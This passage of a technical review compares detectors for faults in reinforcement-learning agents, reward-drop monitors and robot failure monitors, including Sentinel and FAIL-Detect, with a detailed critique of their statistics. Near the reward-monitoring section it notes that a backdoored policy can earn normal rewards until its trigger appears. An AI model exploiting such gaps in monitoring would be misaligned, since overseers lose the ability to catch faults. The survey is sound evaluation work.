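| Stuck actuator | The craft repeats an old engine command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 0.509 |
| Gradual drift | Scaled dynamics that build up over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 0.487 |
| Observation delay | Readings arrive up to 10 steps late | PEDM | 0.697 | 0.846 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Scaled dynamics, but only while the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 0.876 |

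The kernel density detector did best on the stuck actuator because the fault soon takes the craft into unusual states. It detects those states, so its success doesn't mean it can diagnose an engine fault. Even with an AUROC of 0.919, it would flag half of all clean steps if an operator set it to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

When observations are delayed, successive readings still follow normal physics and conflict only with the logged actions. If the policy has chosen the same action for the last ten steps, that conflict disappears.

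Action-conditioned dynamics is hard partly because of how the benchmark labels the steps. Every step after the fault begins counts as anomalous, including those where the main engine is off and the physics is normal. Suppose the engine fires on a share p of the steps. A detector that caught all of these and scored the rest like clean steps would have an AUROC of

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2,

or 0.65 if the engine fires on 30% of the steps. A detector can do better only if it remembers earlier steps or if the fault has also moved the craft into unusual states.

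Results also depend heavily on a fault's severity. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when each change of state was 15% too large and 0.927 when it was 120% too large. Researchers who choose the severity after seeing the scores can therefore make a detector look weak or strong. The July study used only one policy in one environment, and Mittag and colleagues present its ranking as a demonstration of the benchmark.

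### How ACTI scores a transition

The November study introduced a detector called action-conditioned transition irreversibility (ACTI). Mittag and colleagues designed it to distinguish anomalous transitions from normal ones that are merely hard to predict, such as a landing. They took the idea from fluctuation theorems in physics, which relate the probability of a sequence of events to that of its reverse.

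ACTI has two small neural networks. The forward network f receives the current state and action and predicts the change to the next state. The reverse network g receives the next state and the same action and predicts the change back. Their errors are

e_f = (sₜ₊₁ − sₜ) − f(sₜ, aₜ)

e_r = (sₜ − sₜ₊₁) − g(sₜ₊₁, aₜ).

ACTI treats the errors as Gaussian, with covariances estimated from clean data. This turns each network into a model of how likely a transition is, q_f for the forward direction and q_r for the reverse. The raw score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

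iₜ = log q_f(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − log q_r(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ).

If there is one feature and both error variances are 1, each log-likelihood is −e²/2 plus a constant, where e is the error. If a normal landing produces an error of 3 in both directions, each log-likelihood falls by 4.5 and the difference stays at 0. If a fault produces a forward error of 3 and a reverse error of 1, the difference is −4.5 + 0.5 = −4. The hope was that errors from ordinary difficulty would cancel out, as in the landing, and errors from anomalies would not.

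The next step removes normal drift. From 20 clean episodes, ACTI estimates the average μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) of the raw score at each timestep. It then computes

zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t).

If the raw score at step 300 normally averages 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, values of 2.4 and 0 both give a z of 3. We take the absolute value of the difference because a fault can move it either way. In a test on the video game Breakout, this version had an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.491 for the signed difference and 0.548 for its negative.

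The final anomaly score is the average over the last 20 steps, or over all the steps so far if there are fewer:

Sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₉) / 20.

Averaging helps reveal weak but persistent faults. If the clean raw scores follow a bell curve, z averages about 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6. A fault that raises the average to 1.2 moves a single score by only two thirds of a standard deviation. The average of 20 independent scores has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the same change is about three standard deviations. Neighbouring scores are not fully independent, so the real gain is smaller. The average also takes 20 steps to reflect the fault fully.

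Calibrating at each timestep requires episodes that follow a similar schedule, so it suits a lander that always starts from the top of the screen better than a warehouse robot that works all day. *ReAP* (2026) also uses thresholds that vary with time in a failure monitor for robots, and tries setting them by timestep, by the share of the task completed and by stage of the task.

### Choosing faults without looking at detectors

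The six environments were LunarLander, Acrobot, the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, and a simplified version of Breakout. For Breakout, a fixed random projection turned the 1,600 binary pixels of four successive frames into 128 numbers. Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies in each environment and kept all of them regardless of performance. They fitted and calibrated the detectors separately for each policy and used the policy, rather than the episode, as the unit of replication. Thousands of steps from one policy reflect the same learned behavior and the same fitted detectors, so treating them as independent would overstate the certainty of the results.

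To choose severities, the researchers ran a pilot policy from 20 starting seeds and measured how much each fault changed the data. The measure varied by fault, and examples include the gap between faulty and clean states and how often the executed action differed from the command. They then picked five levels, at roughly 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect they could achieve. No detector had scored any of this data. They had decided in advance on three main comparisons: ACTI against PEDM, against a version of ACTI without actions, and against a version with only the forward network.

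The selection rules excluded 15 of the 54 combinations of environment and fault:

- In six, severe faults made the simulation numerically unstable.
- In four, all of them observation delays, a higher severity sometimes had a smaller effect. Repetitive movement may explain this, since a running robot's reading from one full stride ago is nearly correct.
- In three, the experimenters could not find five distinct levels.
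- In two, the action that triggered the fault was too rare or too common.

Only four faults qualified in every environment: noise, missing readings, regime switch and stuck actuator. Mittag and colleagues had required six, but lowered the minimum after seeing which faults qualified and before testing any detector. The main ranking uses only these four, so it leaves out the two hardest faults of the July study. The higher scores in November therefore do not show that detection had improved.

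### The November ranking

The table averages the results over the four shared faults, five severities and six environments. The last column is the median time to score one transition, in microseconds.

| Detector | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection | Delay (steps) | Time (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 0.128 | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| ACTI with occupancy | 0.957 | 0.130 | 15.9 | 1.9 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 0.150 | 17.5 | 1.7 |
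| PEDM | 0.917 | 0.220 | 12.5 | 222 |
| Forward prediction error | 0.911 | 0.240 | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 0.206 | 46.4 | 18,439 |
| DEXTER+C | 0.900 | 0.285 | 131.8 | 18,439 |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 0.221 | 38.9 | 14.4 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 0.345 | 27.1 | 2.9 |
| Occupancy only | 0.862 | 0.350 | 59.9 | 0.3 |
| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 0.329 | 30.7 | 0.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.385 | 53.1 | 0.04 |
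| CUSUM | 0.740 | 0.505 | 182.5 | 2.6 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 0.608 | 47.2 | 38.1 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 0.829 | 225.3 | 14.7 |

"Occupancy" is the Mahalanobis distance of the current state and action together. Adding it did not improve ACTI.

ACTI's lead was largest for weak faults. At the lowest severity, its AUROC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for PEDM and 0.780 for DEXTER. At the highest severities, the detectors that model transitions were within about 0.02 of each other. Among the environments, ACTI was furthest ahead of PEDM in Breakout, with 0.909 against 0.805.

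PEDM and DEXTER had closer scores than their ranks suggest. DEXTER was better on LunarLander and Breakout, and PEDM was better on the other four environments. Nearly all of PEDM's average lead comes from Acrobot, where it scored 0.904 and DEXTER scored 0.832. Neither 2026 study included the correlated noise on which Nasvytis and colleagues found DEXTER far ahead of PEDM. The new ranking therefore does not overturn that result, which nobody has yet repeated with matched times.

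ACTI also took less time to fit, with a median of 7 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for PEDM and 16 minutes for DEXTER. The scoring times are averages per transition, measured on whole saved trajectories. A detector running beside a live agent may be slower because it has to score transitions one at a time.

#### Faults outside the main ranking

Mittag and colleagues also report the 15 combinations that qualified only in particular environments. ACTI and its two variants had the best average AUROC in ten of them, but the ranking varied. With late readings, PEDM scored highest on LunarLander (0.733) and DEXTER+C on Breakout (0.720), while ACTI scored about 0.68 on both. For action-conditioned dynamics, ACTI scored 0.894 on Breakout, compared with 0.600 for PEDM, but no detector exceeded 0.645 on Acrobot.

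### The reverse model did not help

ACTI-Forward keeps the calibration and smoothing but removes the reverse network. It uses only −log q_f, which is half the squared Mahalanobis distance of the forward prediction error, plus a constant. If comparing the two directions of time explained ACTI's success, this version should have done worse.

ACTI-Forward performed as well as ACTI or better. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher and its false-positive rate slightly lower, though neither difference was statistically significant. Its AUPRC was 0.004 higher and it raised alarms 2.2 steps sooner, both significant differences. A version with only the reverse network also performed about as well as ACTI. Mittag and colleagues recommend ACTI-Forward over ACTI.

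They suggest that calibration at each timestep may already remove much of the shared difficulty that the reverse network was supposed to cancel, and that the two networks' errors may be closely related because both learn from the same transitions and actions. A third possibility is that the subtraction cancels some of the evidence along with the difficulty. For example, a random error in the latest reading makes the observed change wrong by the same amount in both directions. If both log-likelihoods fall equally, their difference will not change.

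In tests of the other components, averaging over 20 steps instead of using single scores raised the AUROC at the middle severity from 0.929 to 0.969 and delayed the alarm from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Calibrating at each timestep, rather than once for the whole episode, raised the AUROC by 0.009 and triggered the alarm about 16 steps earlier. As in the example of detector B, removing drift helps even when drift no longer raises the AUROC.

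Including the action raised the detector's score by 0.010 and cut the detection delay by about 6 steps. The benefit was small, probably because these policies nearly always choose the same action in a given state, so the state already indicates the action. The benefit was larger for late readings on LunarLander, where the detector scored 0.517, close to chance, without actions and about 0.68 with them.

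ACTI beat PEDM by 0.041, about as much as smoothing alone added to ACTI at the middle severity. PEDM scored each transition separately, without smoothing or calibration at each timestep. Mittag and colleagues did not test PEDM with these additions, so it is unclear how much of ACTI's lead would remain. Both additions could be worth trying on almost any detector, because they require only its scores and some clean episodes.

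### Detections in episodes without faults

The November study repeated the check on entirely clean episodes. Mittag and colleagues labelled the later steps as anomalous, and eight of the fifteen detectors scored them significantly differently from the earlier steps: PEDM, ACTI, CUSUM, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density, the autoencoder, the time-series features and the Lyapunov detector. ACTI's result is surprising because it calibrates its scores at every timestep, but a profile estimated from only 20 episodes probably leaves some drift.

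The two DEXTER detectors, forward prediction error, and ensemble disagreement were among the seven that showed no significant drift. Ensemble disagreement had drifted on LunarLander in July, so drift can depend on the environment and policy as well as the detector.

To check that matching times had not also removed real detection, Mittag and colleagues took each faulty episode and its clean twin and randomly swapped their labels in blocks of 25 steps, because neighbouring scores are related. Compared with 1,000 rounds of these swaps, all fifteen detectors separated the true labels better than chance could explain.

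The within-episode comparison had also misled the researchers. In an early pilot with one policy and unmatched times, including the action seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09. With ten policies per environment and matched times, the gain was 0.010. Because the number of policies also changed, drift may not account for the whole difference.

### How the threshold changes the delay

PEDM's average detection delay was 271.9 steps in July, with its threshold at the highest held-out clean score, and 12.5 steps in November, with the threshold at the 95th percentile. In July it never raised an alarm for action-conditioned dynamics, and it took an average of 115 steps to detect even the fault it detected fastest.

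The environments and faults also changed, so the threshold does not explain the whole difference. The other detectors give a rough idea of how much the threshold matters. Mahalanobis distance, kernel density, ensemble disagreement and the autoencoder set their thresholds at a high percentile in both studies, and their delays fell by a factor of about two to five, compared with a factor of 22 for PEDM.

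With the lower threshold, PEDM raised false alarms on 4.9% of clean steps in November. Random alarms at that rate would flag a fault after about 20 steps on average, so delays of 11 or 12 steps are less impressive than they look. This comparison is approximate because real false alarms tend to cluster. DEXTER+C was the only detector with a threshold based on the highest score in each clean episode, which is closer to what an operator would want, and it took 131.8 steps to detect a fault.

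### Limits of the two studies

All the tests took place in simulation, where faults began abruptly at a fixed time and never overlapped. Matched-time comparison is much easier in simulation because a simulator can repeat an episode with the same seed. A physical robot can repeat a task without the fault, but never under exactly the same conditions.

Every detector learned from clean episodes, and Mittag and colleagues did not test what happens when some training episodes contain faults. They also did not test DEEDEE, Aljaafari and colleagues' faster alternative to DEXTER, or Prashant and colleagues' reconstruction detector.

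The same three researchers carried out both studies, and they designed both the benchmark and the detector that ranked first on it. However, they fixed their main comparisons in advance and reported that their central idea brought no benefit, which makes bias in favour of ACTI less of a concern. Independent researchers would still need to confirm the ranking, preferably with faults that the detectors' developers have not seen.

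None of the fifteen detectors uses the reward, so every score stayed exactly the same when Mittag and colleagues changed only the reward. A version of CUSUM that received the reward could detect these changes when they were severe. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 for the mildest changes to 0.96 for the most severe.

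## Detecting a fall in reward

A detector that looks for unusual inputs may raise an alarm while the agent is still working well, and it cannot detect a change that affects only the reward. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) monitor only the reward, using a method that needs no model of the environment and no access to the policy.

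The method needs a reference set of rewards from many episodes recorded while the agent was performing well. In a later summary of the work, Greenberg suggests collecting these during the test period before a product goes on the market. Several times per episode, the monitor checks whether recent rewards are significantly lower than the reference. The method assumes that episodes are independent of one another, but not that the steps within an episode are.

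### Why a plain average wastes information

The obvious test compares the average reward of recent episodes with the reference average, giving every step the same weight. Greenberg and Mannor recorded 10,000 episodes of a trained agent in HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, and found that the variance of the reward changed throughout the episode and that rewards hundreds of steps apart were correlated. In Pendulum, the variance at some steps was up to 100,000 times that at others. A small drop in reward is strong evidence of a problem at a step where the reward hardly varies, but may be chance at a noisy step.

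To find better weights, let X be the list of rewards in one episode, Σ their covariance matrix, w a list of weights and **1** a list of ones. If every reward falls by d, the weighted sum wᵀX falls by d·wᵀ**1**. Its standard deviation is √(wᵀΣw), so the signal-to-noise ratio is

d·wᵀ**1** / √(wᵀΣw).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(wᵀ**1**)² ≤ (wᵀΣw)(**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**),

with equality when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹**1**. The best weight for each step is therefore the sum of its row in the inverse covariance matrix. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this is 1 divided by the variance.

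Suppose an episode has two uncorrelated rewards with variances 1 and 100, and both fall by d. The weights are then 1 and 0.01. The last column shows how many episodes the monitor must average for a drop of d = 0.5 to reach three standard deviations.

| Statistic | Fall | Standard deviation | Ratio | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2d | 10.05 | 0.199d | 909 |
| First reward only | d | 1 | 1.000d | 36 |
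| Weighted sum | 1.01d | 1.005 | 1.005d | 36 |

Averaging over K episodes multiplies the ratio by √K, so a ratio about five times as high reduces the number of episodes needed by a factor of about 25. The plain sum does worse than ignoring the noisy reward.

Correlation can make a weight negative. With variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.9, the best weights are proportional to 2.2 and −0.8. The monitor uses the noisier reward mainly to estimate and subtract the noise that the two share. The ratio is 1.36d, compared with 0.68d for the plain sum. But if only the second reward falls, the weighted sum rises, as if the agent had improved.

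### When the weighted test is optimal

The argument so far finds the best weighted sum, but some other kind of statistic might do better. Greenberg and Mannor rule this out for rewards that follow a multivariate normal distribution, provided that every reward falls by the same amount and the covariance stays the same. The Neyman–Pearson lemma says that the best test compares how likely the data are under the two hypotheses. Twice the logarithm of the healthy likelihood divided by the degraded one is

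2d·**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹(X − μ) + d²·**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**,

where μ is the list of average rewards in the reference. The data enter this expression only through the weighted sum, so an alarm when that sum falls below a threshold is optimal: no test with the same false-alarm probability detects the drop more often. The weights don't depend on d, so the operator doesn't need to know the size of the drop in advance. The result applies to a single test on a fixed amount of data. It doesn't show that repeated testing finds a fault as soon as possible.

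Real rewards were clearly not normal in any of the environments tested. Without normality, the weighted test may no longer be the best one, but over many episodes it is still at least as good as the plain average at detecting a uniform drop. The gain, measured as the factor by which it reduces the number of episodes needed, is

(**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)(**1**ᵀΣ**1**) / T²,

where T is the number of rewards per episode. In the two-step example, this is 25.5. Greenberg and Mannor state that there is a gain whenever the eigenvalues of Σ differ, which is slightly too strong. Two rewards with variance 1 and correlation ρ have eigenvalues 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, but their best weights are equal, so the gain is exactly 1.

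### Drops that affect only part of an episode

A fault may lower the reward only at certain times, for example while the agent is accelerating. For such cases, Greenberg and Mannor assume that an unknown fraction p of the steps loses reward. An exact likelihood test would have to try every possible set of affected steps, so they instead subtract the reference averages from the rewards, multiply the differences by Σ⁻¹ and add up the results for each timestep across recent episodes. The score is the sum of the lowest fraction p of these totals.

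The experiments used p = 0.9. The HalfCheetah rewards were averages over blocks of 25 steps, giving 40 values per episode, so the test kept the 36 lowest totals and dropped the four highest. Dropping the highest totals makes improvements at a few heavily weighted steps less likely to mask a fall elsewhere.

The paper calls this test near-optimal because the gap between its detection rate and the best possible rate shrinks at least in proportion to the drop d. This guarantee is weak because, as d shrinks, the healthy and degraded data become nearly indistinguishable, and even the best test detects the drop only slightly more often than it raises a false alarm. A monitor that raised alarms at random, at the permitted false-alarm rate, would satisfy the same guarantee, so the evidence for the partial test comes from its experimental results.

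### Controlling false alarms under repeated testing

The HalfCheetah monitor ran two tests 40 times per episode, one on rewards from the last 5 episodes and one on rewards from the last 50. The short period catches large drops quickly, and the long one helps find small ones. Over 50 episodes this adds up to 4,000 tests. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm would be almost certain. Dividing the 5% by 4,000 would be safe but far too strict, because neighbouring tests share most of their data and tend to give false alarms together.

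Greenberg and Mannor instead set the threshold by simulation, with a procedure they call BFAR (bootstrap for false alarm rate control):

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference, with replacement, and join them into an artificial healthy run.
2. Carry out every scheduled test on this run. For each test, compute a p-value, which is roughly the share of healthy data of the same length that would score at least as low.
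3. Record the smallest p-value in the run.
4. Repeat this many times, and set the threshold so that only 5% of the artificial runs have a smallest p-value below it.

Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations between steps within each episode, which drawing single steps would destroy. The procedure also works for several statistics at once, since the smallest p-value can come from any of them. A detector can be calibrated on the highest score in each clean episode, and this procedure extends that idea to runs of many episodes.

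With the resulting limit, the monitor has a 5% chance of raising any false alarm in 50 HalfCheetah episodes, which is much stricter than a 5% false-alarm rate per step or per episode. An operator who restarted the monitor after each alarm could still expect roughly one false alarm per 1,000 healthy episodes.

### Experiments in three environments

The experiments used Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Greenberg and Mannor trained one agent in each, froze it and ran 100 tests per scenario.

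| Environment | Steps per episode | Reference episodes | Episodes per test | Look-back (episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 200 | 3,000 | 30 | 3 and 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 5 and 50 |
| Humanoid | 200 | 5,000 | 30 | 3 and 30 |

They raised the control cost, a penalty for using force, in every environment. They also changed the pendulum's length and mass and added noise to its actions. In HalfCheetah they changed gravity and mass, and in Humanoid the size of the legs. They compared the uniform and partial tests with the plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test, which checks for any change in a list of averages, including improvements. All the tests used the same reference data and the same method for setting thresholds.

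On fresh healthy episodes, false-alarm rates were close to the intended 5%. The new tests detected the higher control costs in all three environments and the noise in Pendulum in every run, usually within a few episodes. The three standard tests had very poor detection rates in these scenarios. In Pendulum, the plain mean did not detect the change even when the control cost tripled.

These scenarios suit the new tests particularly well. Higher control costs reduce reward almost uniformly, as the weighted test assumes. They also leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, because a frozen policy doesn't respond to the penalty and the penalty doesn't affect the physics. The results show that the tests are sensitive to small changes in reward, but not how early they would detect that an agent is starting to fail.

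The standard tests sometimes performed worse with more data. In some HalfCheetah scenarios, they detected the change more often from the first 100 steps than from one or ten full episodes. The later steps are noisier, as in the two-step example, where adding the second reward at full weight obscured the signal in the first.

#### When the weights mislead

The uniform test failed on Pendulum with a longer pole because some rewards fell but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly. The partial test worked despite a similar problem in HalfCheetah with increased gravity, but it failed with Pendulum's extreme weights. Only a mixed test, which runs the partial test alongside standard ones, gave at least reasonable results in every scenario. According to the paper's main text, the mixed test includes both the plain mean and Hotelling's test, but the appendix lists only the mean.

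With a shorter pole, the tests detected a fall in reward at heavily weighted steps even though the average reward had gone up. Greenberg and Mannor count this as an advantage, because a slight change may be an early sign of a harmful one. An operator who wanted alarms only when the agent performed worse overall would call such a detection a false alarm.

### Reward monitoring in 2026

Two studies from 2026 tested simpler reward monitors, with poor results. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) compared a reward monitor with one that measures how closely states and actions are tied to the next states. They tested 21 frozen HalfCheetah agents under eight mild changes, such as 10% more gravity or 1% noise on the actions. The reward monitor detected 44.0% of the changes, with a median delay of about 9,200 steps, compared with 89.3% and about 2,100 steps for the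 other monitor.

The reward monitor in this study used a plain average over 300 steps and raised an alarm when that average was more than three standard deviations from normal. Hafez and colleagues applied the same rule to the other monitor, which checked four quantities instead of one, and they did not measure false alarms on separate healthy data. Each run continued for 36 episodes after the change, enough for 120 separate windows of 300 steps. If the window averages were independent and followed a bell curve, a single quantity would cross its limit by chance in about 28% of runs with no change, and four quantities would do so more often, which is the problem BFAR addresses. Still, each of the four quantities separately detected 69% to 73% of the changes, well above the figure for reward.

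Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, monitored two agents that were still learning to cooperate. They changed the task after 20,000 episodes and applied a statistical test to the total reward per episode. With the raw totals, the test detected each of two kinds of change in only one run out of three. With a moving average over eight episodes, it detected them within about 100 episodes on average but raised about 300 false alarms before the change, probably because overlapping averages are strongly correlated and the test treats its data as independent. Another processing step reduced the false alarms to about ten but increased the average delay to about 250 episodes.

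Neither study tried weights based on the covariance, so they don't show how well Greenberg and Mannor's method would have done. Repeated testing is also a problem when engineers decide whether to replace a robot's policy with a newer version. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) uses a sequential test designed to keep its error rate valid however long the evaluation continues. Among 76 pairs of policies, the test accepted 11 of the 12 real improvements and none of the others.

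### Monitoring performance or inputs

The main advantage of monitoring reward is that most harmless changes don't trigger an alarm. Some of the changes that the reward monitor missed in the study by Hafez and colleagues may have had little effect on the agent's performance, in which case no alarm was needed. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) trains a robot policy with a guaranteed limit on its expected cost under training conditions. Its detector is likewise designed to respond only to changes that matter for the task.

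Monitoring for a fall in reward only works if the reward is available after deployment, which it often isn't. *Bayesian Online Non-Stationary Detection for Robust Reinforcement Learning* proposes an approximate reward computed from states and actions alone. Because this estimate relies on observed states, a faulty sensor could corrupt it along with the agent's observations. Even an accurate reward covers only what its designers chose to measure, and a backdoored policy can earn normal rewards until its trigger appears.

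The reference also has to be large and stay valid. In HalfCheetah, 300 episodes were enough to set a reliable false-alarm rate, and using more made little difference to detection in the two scenarios tested. That is still ten times the 30 clean episodes that Mittag and colleagues used to fit each detector in their benchmark. Engineers also have to renew the reference, like other calibration data, as hardware wears.

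Finally, a reward monitor can detect a problem only after performance suffers. The weighted test can raise an alarm partway through an episode, but a small drop may take dozens of episodes to detect. That delay may be acceptable for a machine that gradually wastes more energy. But if a spacecraft's engine jams, the first clear fall in reward may be the crash. A detector that compares predicted and actual motion could raise an alarm as soon as the craft stops moving as commanded.

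## Failure monitors on physical robots

Most of the tests so far took place in simulators, where a crash does no damage. A physical robot can break things, so robotics researchers have built monitors meant to raise an alarm while there is still time to step in. Many of the policies they monitor were trained without a reward, by imitation, which means that a network learned to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. This section includes that work because it provides tests on hardware, and because a monitor that uses only observations and actions can work for policies trained by either imitation or reinforcement learning.

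### When several actions are right

Robots that learn from demonstrations often use a generative policy. A diffusion policy, for example, starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a plan for the next few movements. Different random numbers can produce different plans for the same scene. This is useful because demonstrators also differ. If some pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy that averaged their paths would hit it.

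Variety in a robot's plans is not in itself a reason for alarm. Suppose −1 stands for passing on the left and +1 for passing on the right. A policy that picks either side equally often, but never the middle, has a variance of 1. A confused policy that spreads its choices evenly from −1 to +1 has a variance of only 1/3, so an alarm based on variance would wrongly rate the first policy as more worrying. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer and colleagues use entropy instead. With the range divided into eight equal bins, the first policy has an entropy of 1 bit and the confused one has 3 bits.

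### How Sentinel compares successive plans

Christopher Agia's 2026 Stanford thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents Sentinel, which checks whether a robot's successive plans agree. Sentinel combines two monitors: STAC ("statistical measures of temporal action consistency"), which checks for erratic behaviour, and a second that checks whether the robot is moving smoothly but making no progress.

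STAC relies on the fact that these robots make a new plan before they finish the old one. In the hardware test, the policy planned 16 movements, carried out four and planned 16 more. The last 12 movements of the old plan therefore cover the same moments as the first 12 of the new one. STAC samples many plans at each of the two times, 256 in this test, and measures the distance between the two sets. One of its distance measures is the maximum mean discrepancy,

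D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)], with k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/β),

where a and a′ are overlapping parts of old plans, b and b′ are the corresponding parts of new plans, and β sets how close two plans must be to count as similar. The table applies this to the obstacle example with β = 1.

| Old plans | New plans | Variance, old and new | Distance D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 1 and 1 | 0 |
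| Half left, half right | All left | 1 and 0 | 0.49 |
| All left | All right | 0 and 0 | 1.96 |

The distance is largest when the policy reverses its decision, which the variance would not show at all. Römer and colleagues point out that STAC also reacts when a policy simply commits to one of two good options, a weakness shown in the middle row. Successful runs contain such moments too, so calibration raises the threshold to allow for them, which makes STAC less sensitive.

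STAC adds up the distances during a run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful runs, using 50 runs for each simulated task and 10 for the real one. Since distances are never negative, the total never falls, so a run that crosses the threshold also ends above it. Calibrating on final totals therefore controls false alarms for the whole run. With only 10 runs, even a threshold at the highest total guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 1/11, or about 9%, not 5%.

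A running total also grows with time, so a failed run may cross the threshold partly because it lasts longer than a successful one. When Chen Xu and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute tested STAC for *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, it raised the alarm at step 352 on average in one simulated task, although successful runs took only 151 steps. With a threshold that varied over time, the average alarm came at step 119.

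The choice of calibration runs also matters. Agia and colleagues removed runs in which the robot succeeded but moved jerkily, because STAC would otherwise have treated jerky movement as normal. They also tried calibrating on the original demonstrations, which would have avoided the need to collect new runs, but this caused many more false alarms because a policy's own runs drift away from the demonstrations even when they succeed.

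### A vision-language model checks for progress

A robot that puts a cloth in the wrong place may still have consistent plans, in which case STAC misses the error. To catch these failures, Sentinel also uses a vision-language model, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images and text. The model receives the video so far at about one frame per second, a detailed description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It is prompted to write and answer its own questions about what the robot and objects are doing, assess the progress and finish with "ok" or "failure". Sentinel raises an alarm if either STAC or the vision-language model detects a failure.

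Agia and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks with a pair of robot arms, closing a box with three lids and covering an object with a cloth. On hardware, a mobile robot with one arm had to push a chair under a table. They caused failures by changing the size of the box or the starting positions of the objects. In the table, a false alarm is any alarm during a successful run.

| Test | STAC: detected / false alarms | Vision-language model | Sentinel |
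|---|---|---|---|
| Box, erratic failures | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
| Box, lack of progress | 65% / 3% | 88% / 11% | 96% / 14% |
| Cloth, lack of progress | 12% / 7% | 79% / 16% | 82% / 20% |
| Chair, real robot | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

An alarm based on the variance of the plans caught only 26% of the erratic box failures. In the cloth task, a majority vote over three differently worded prompts improved Sentinel to 88% detection and 11% false alarms.

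The chair test had only 10 successful and 10 failed runs. STAC missed two failures and the vision-language model missed a different one, so together they caught all ten. This is encouraging, but it leaves a wide range of possible detection rates, since a monitor that catches 74% of failures in the long run would still catch ten out of ten about 5% of the time. The experimenters ran the monitors on recordings, so no alarm stopped the robot. The vision-language model detected failures an average of 12.9 seconds into the run. This probably excludes its response time, which averaged 14 seconds for GPT-4o.

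Each model's reliability depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o did well on the box and the chair, but in the cloth task it called 95% of the successful runs failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model on the cloth task but gave false alarms on about two thirds of successful runs with the box. The table uses the better model for each task, and an operator would need labelled runs to choose it. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. Giving a model only the latest image instead of a video made it nearly useless, and GPT-4o then classed every successful box run as a failure.

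### The logpZO score

Sampling hundreds of plans at every step is slow. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step for STAC, so they left it out of their hardware tests. Their own system, FAIL-Detect, compares several faster scores. One called logpZO worked best overall and took about 0.04 seconds.

To compute logpZO, they train a flow model, a network that learns how to turn observations into random noise. Let O be an observation from a successful demonstration, made up of image features and the robot's joint readings, and let Z be a sample of standard Gaussian noise. Training mixes the two,

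O[s] = O + s(Z − O), for s between 0 and 1,

and teaches the network f to predict the direction Z − O from the mixture O[s] and the value of s. For a new observation, the detector takes one step in the predicted direction and uses the squared length of the result as its score:

ẑ = O + f(O, 0), score = ‖ẑ‖².

According to the paper, ẑ should look like Gaussian noise when the observation is familiar. The log-probability of Gaussian noise is −½‖ẑ‖² plus a constant, so a large squared length would then mean a low probability.

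That reasoning holds if the detector follows the flow in many small steps, as the main text describes, but the appendix uses a single step. At s = 0 the mixture contains no noise, so the network's input carries no information about which Z was drawn. If training pairs observations with independent noise, as is usual, the best prediction is the average of Z − O, which is −O. A perfectly trained network would give ẑ = 0 for every familiar observation. For a familiar reading of 2, it would return −2 and the score would be 0. For an unfamiliar reading of 10, it might return −7, and the score would be 9. In this form, logpZO can still work well, but it measures how badly the network reproduces its input, much like an autoencoder's reconstruction error, rather than a probability.

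Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and two tasks on a real two-armed robot. In one real task, the robot had to fold a towel twice and push it to the corner of the table, and in the other it had to pick up a fallen cup and wipe up the spill. They made the tasks harder by pulling on the towel during a run, starting with it crumpled beside an unfamiliar blue spatula, or replacing the cleaning towel with a green one. Each test on the real robot had 20 or 50 runs.

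The study reports balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Guessing gives 50%. The best failure score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. These averages are optimistic because the best score was chosen separately for each setting after the results were known. On hardware, logpZO came first in 7 of 12 comparisons and in the top three in 9. Its alarms often coincided with visible mistakes, such as a part slipping out of the gripper or a failed second fold. But the learned scores sometimes relied on simple signals, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the images.

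### Unfamiliar scenes and failing tasks

Most of FAIL-Detect's scores did worse in the unfamiliar hardware settings when thresholds were set only on familiar conditions, and some flagged almost every successful run. Xu and colleagues got better results by calibrating on successful runs from the new setting, but an operator can't do this for a change that nobody expected. They also note that many of the successful runs in the new settings were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm.

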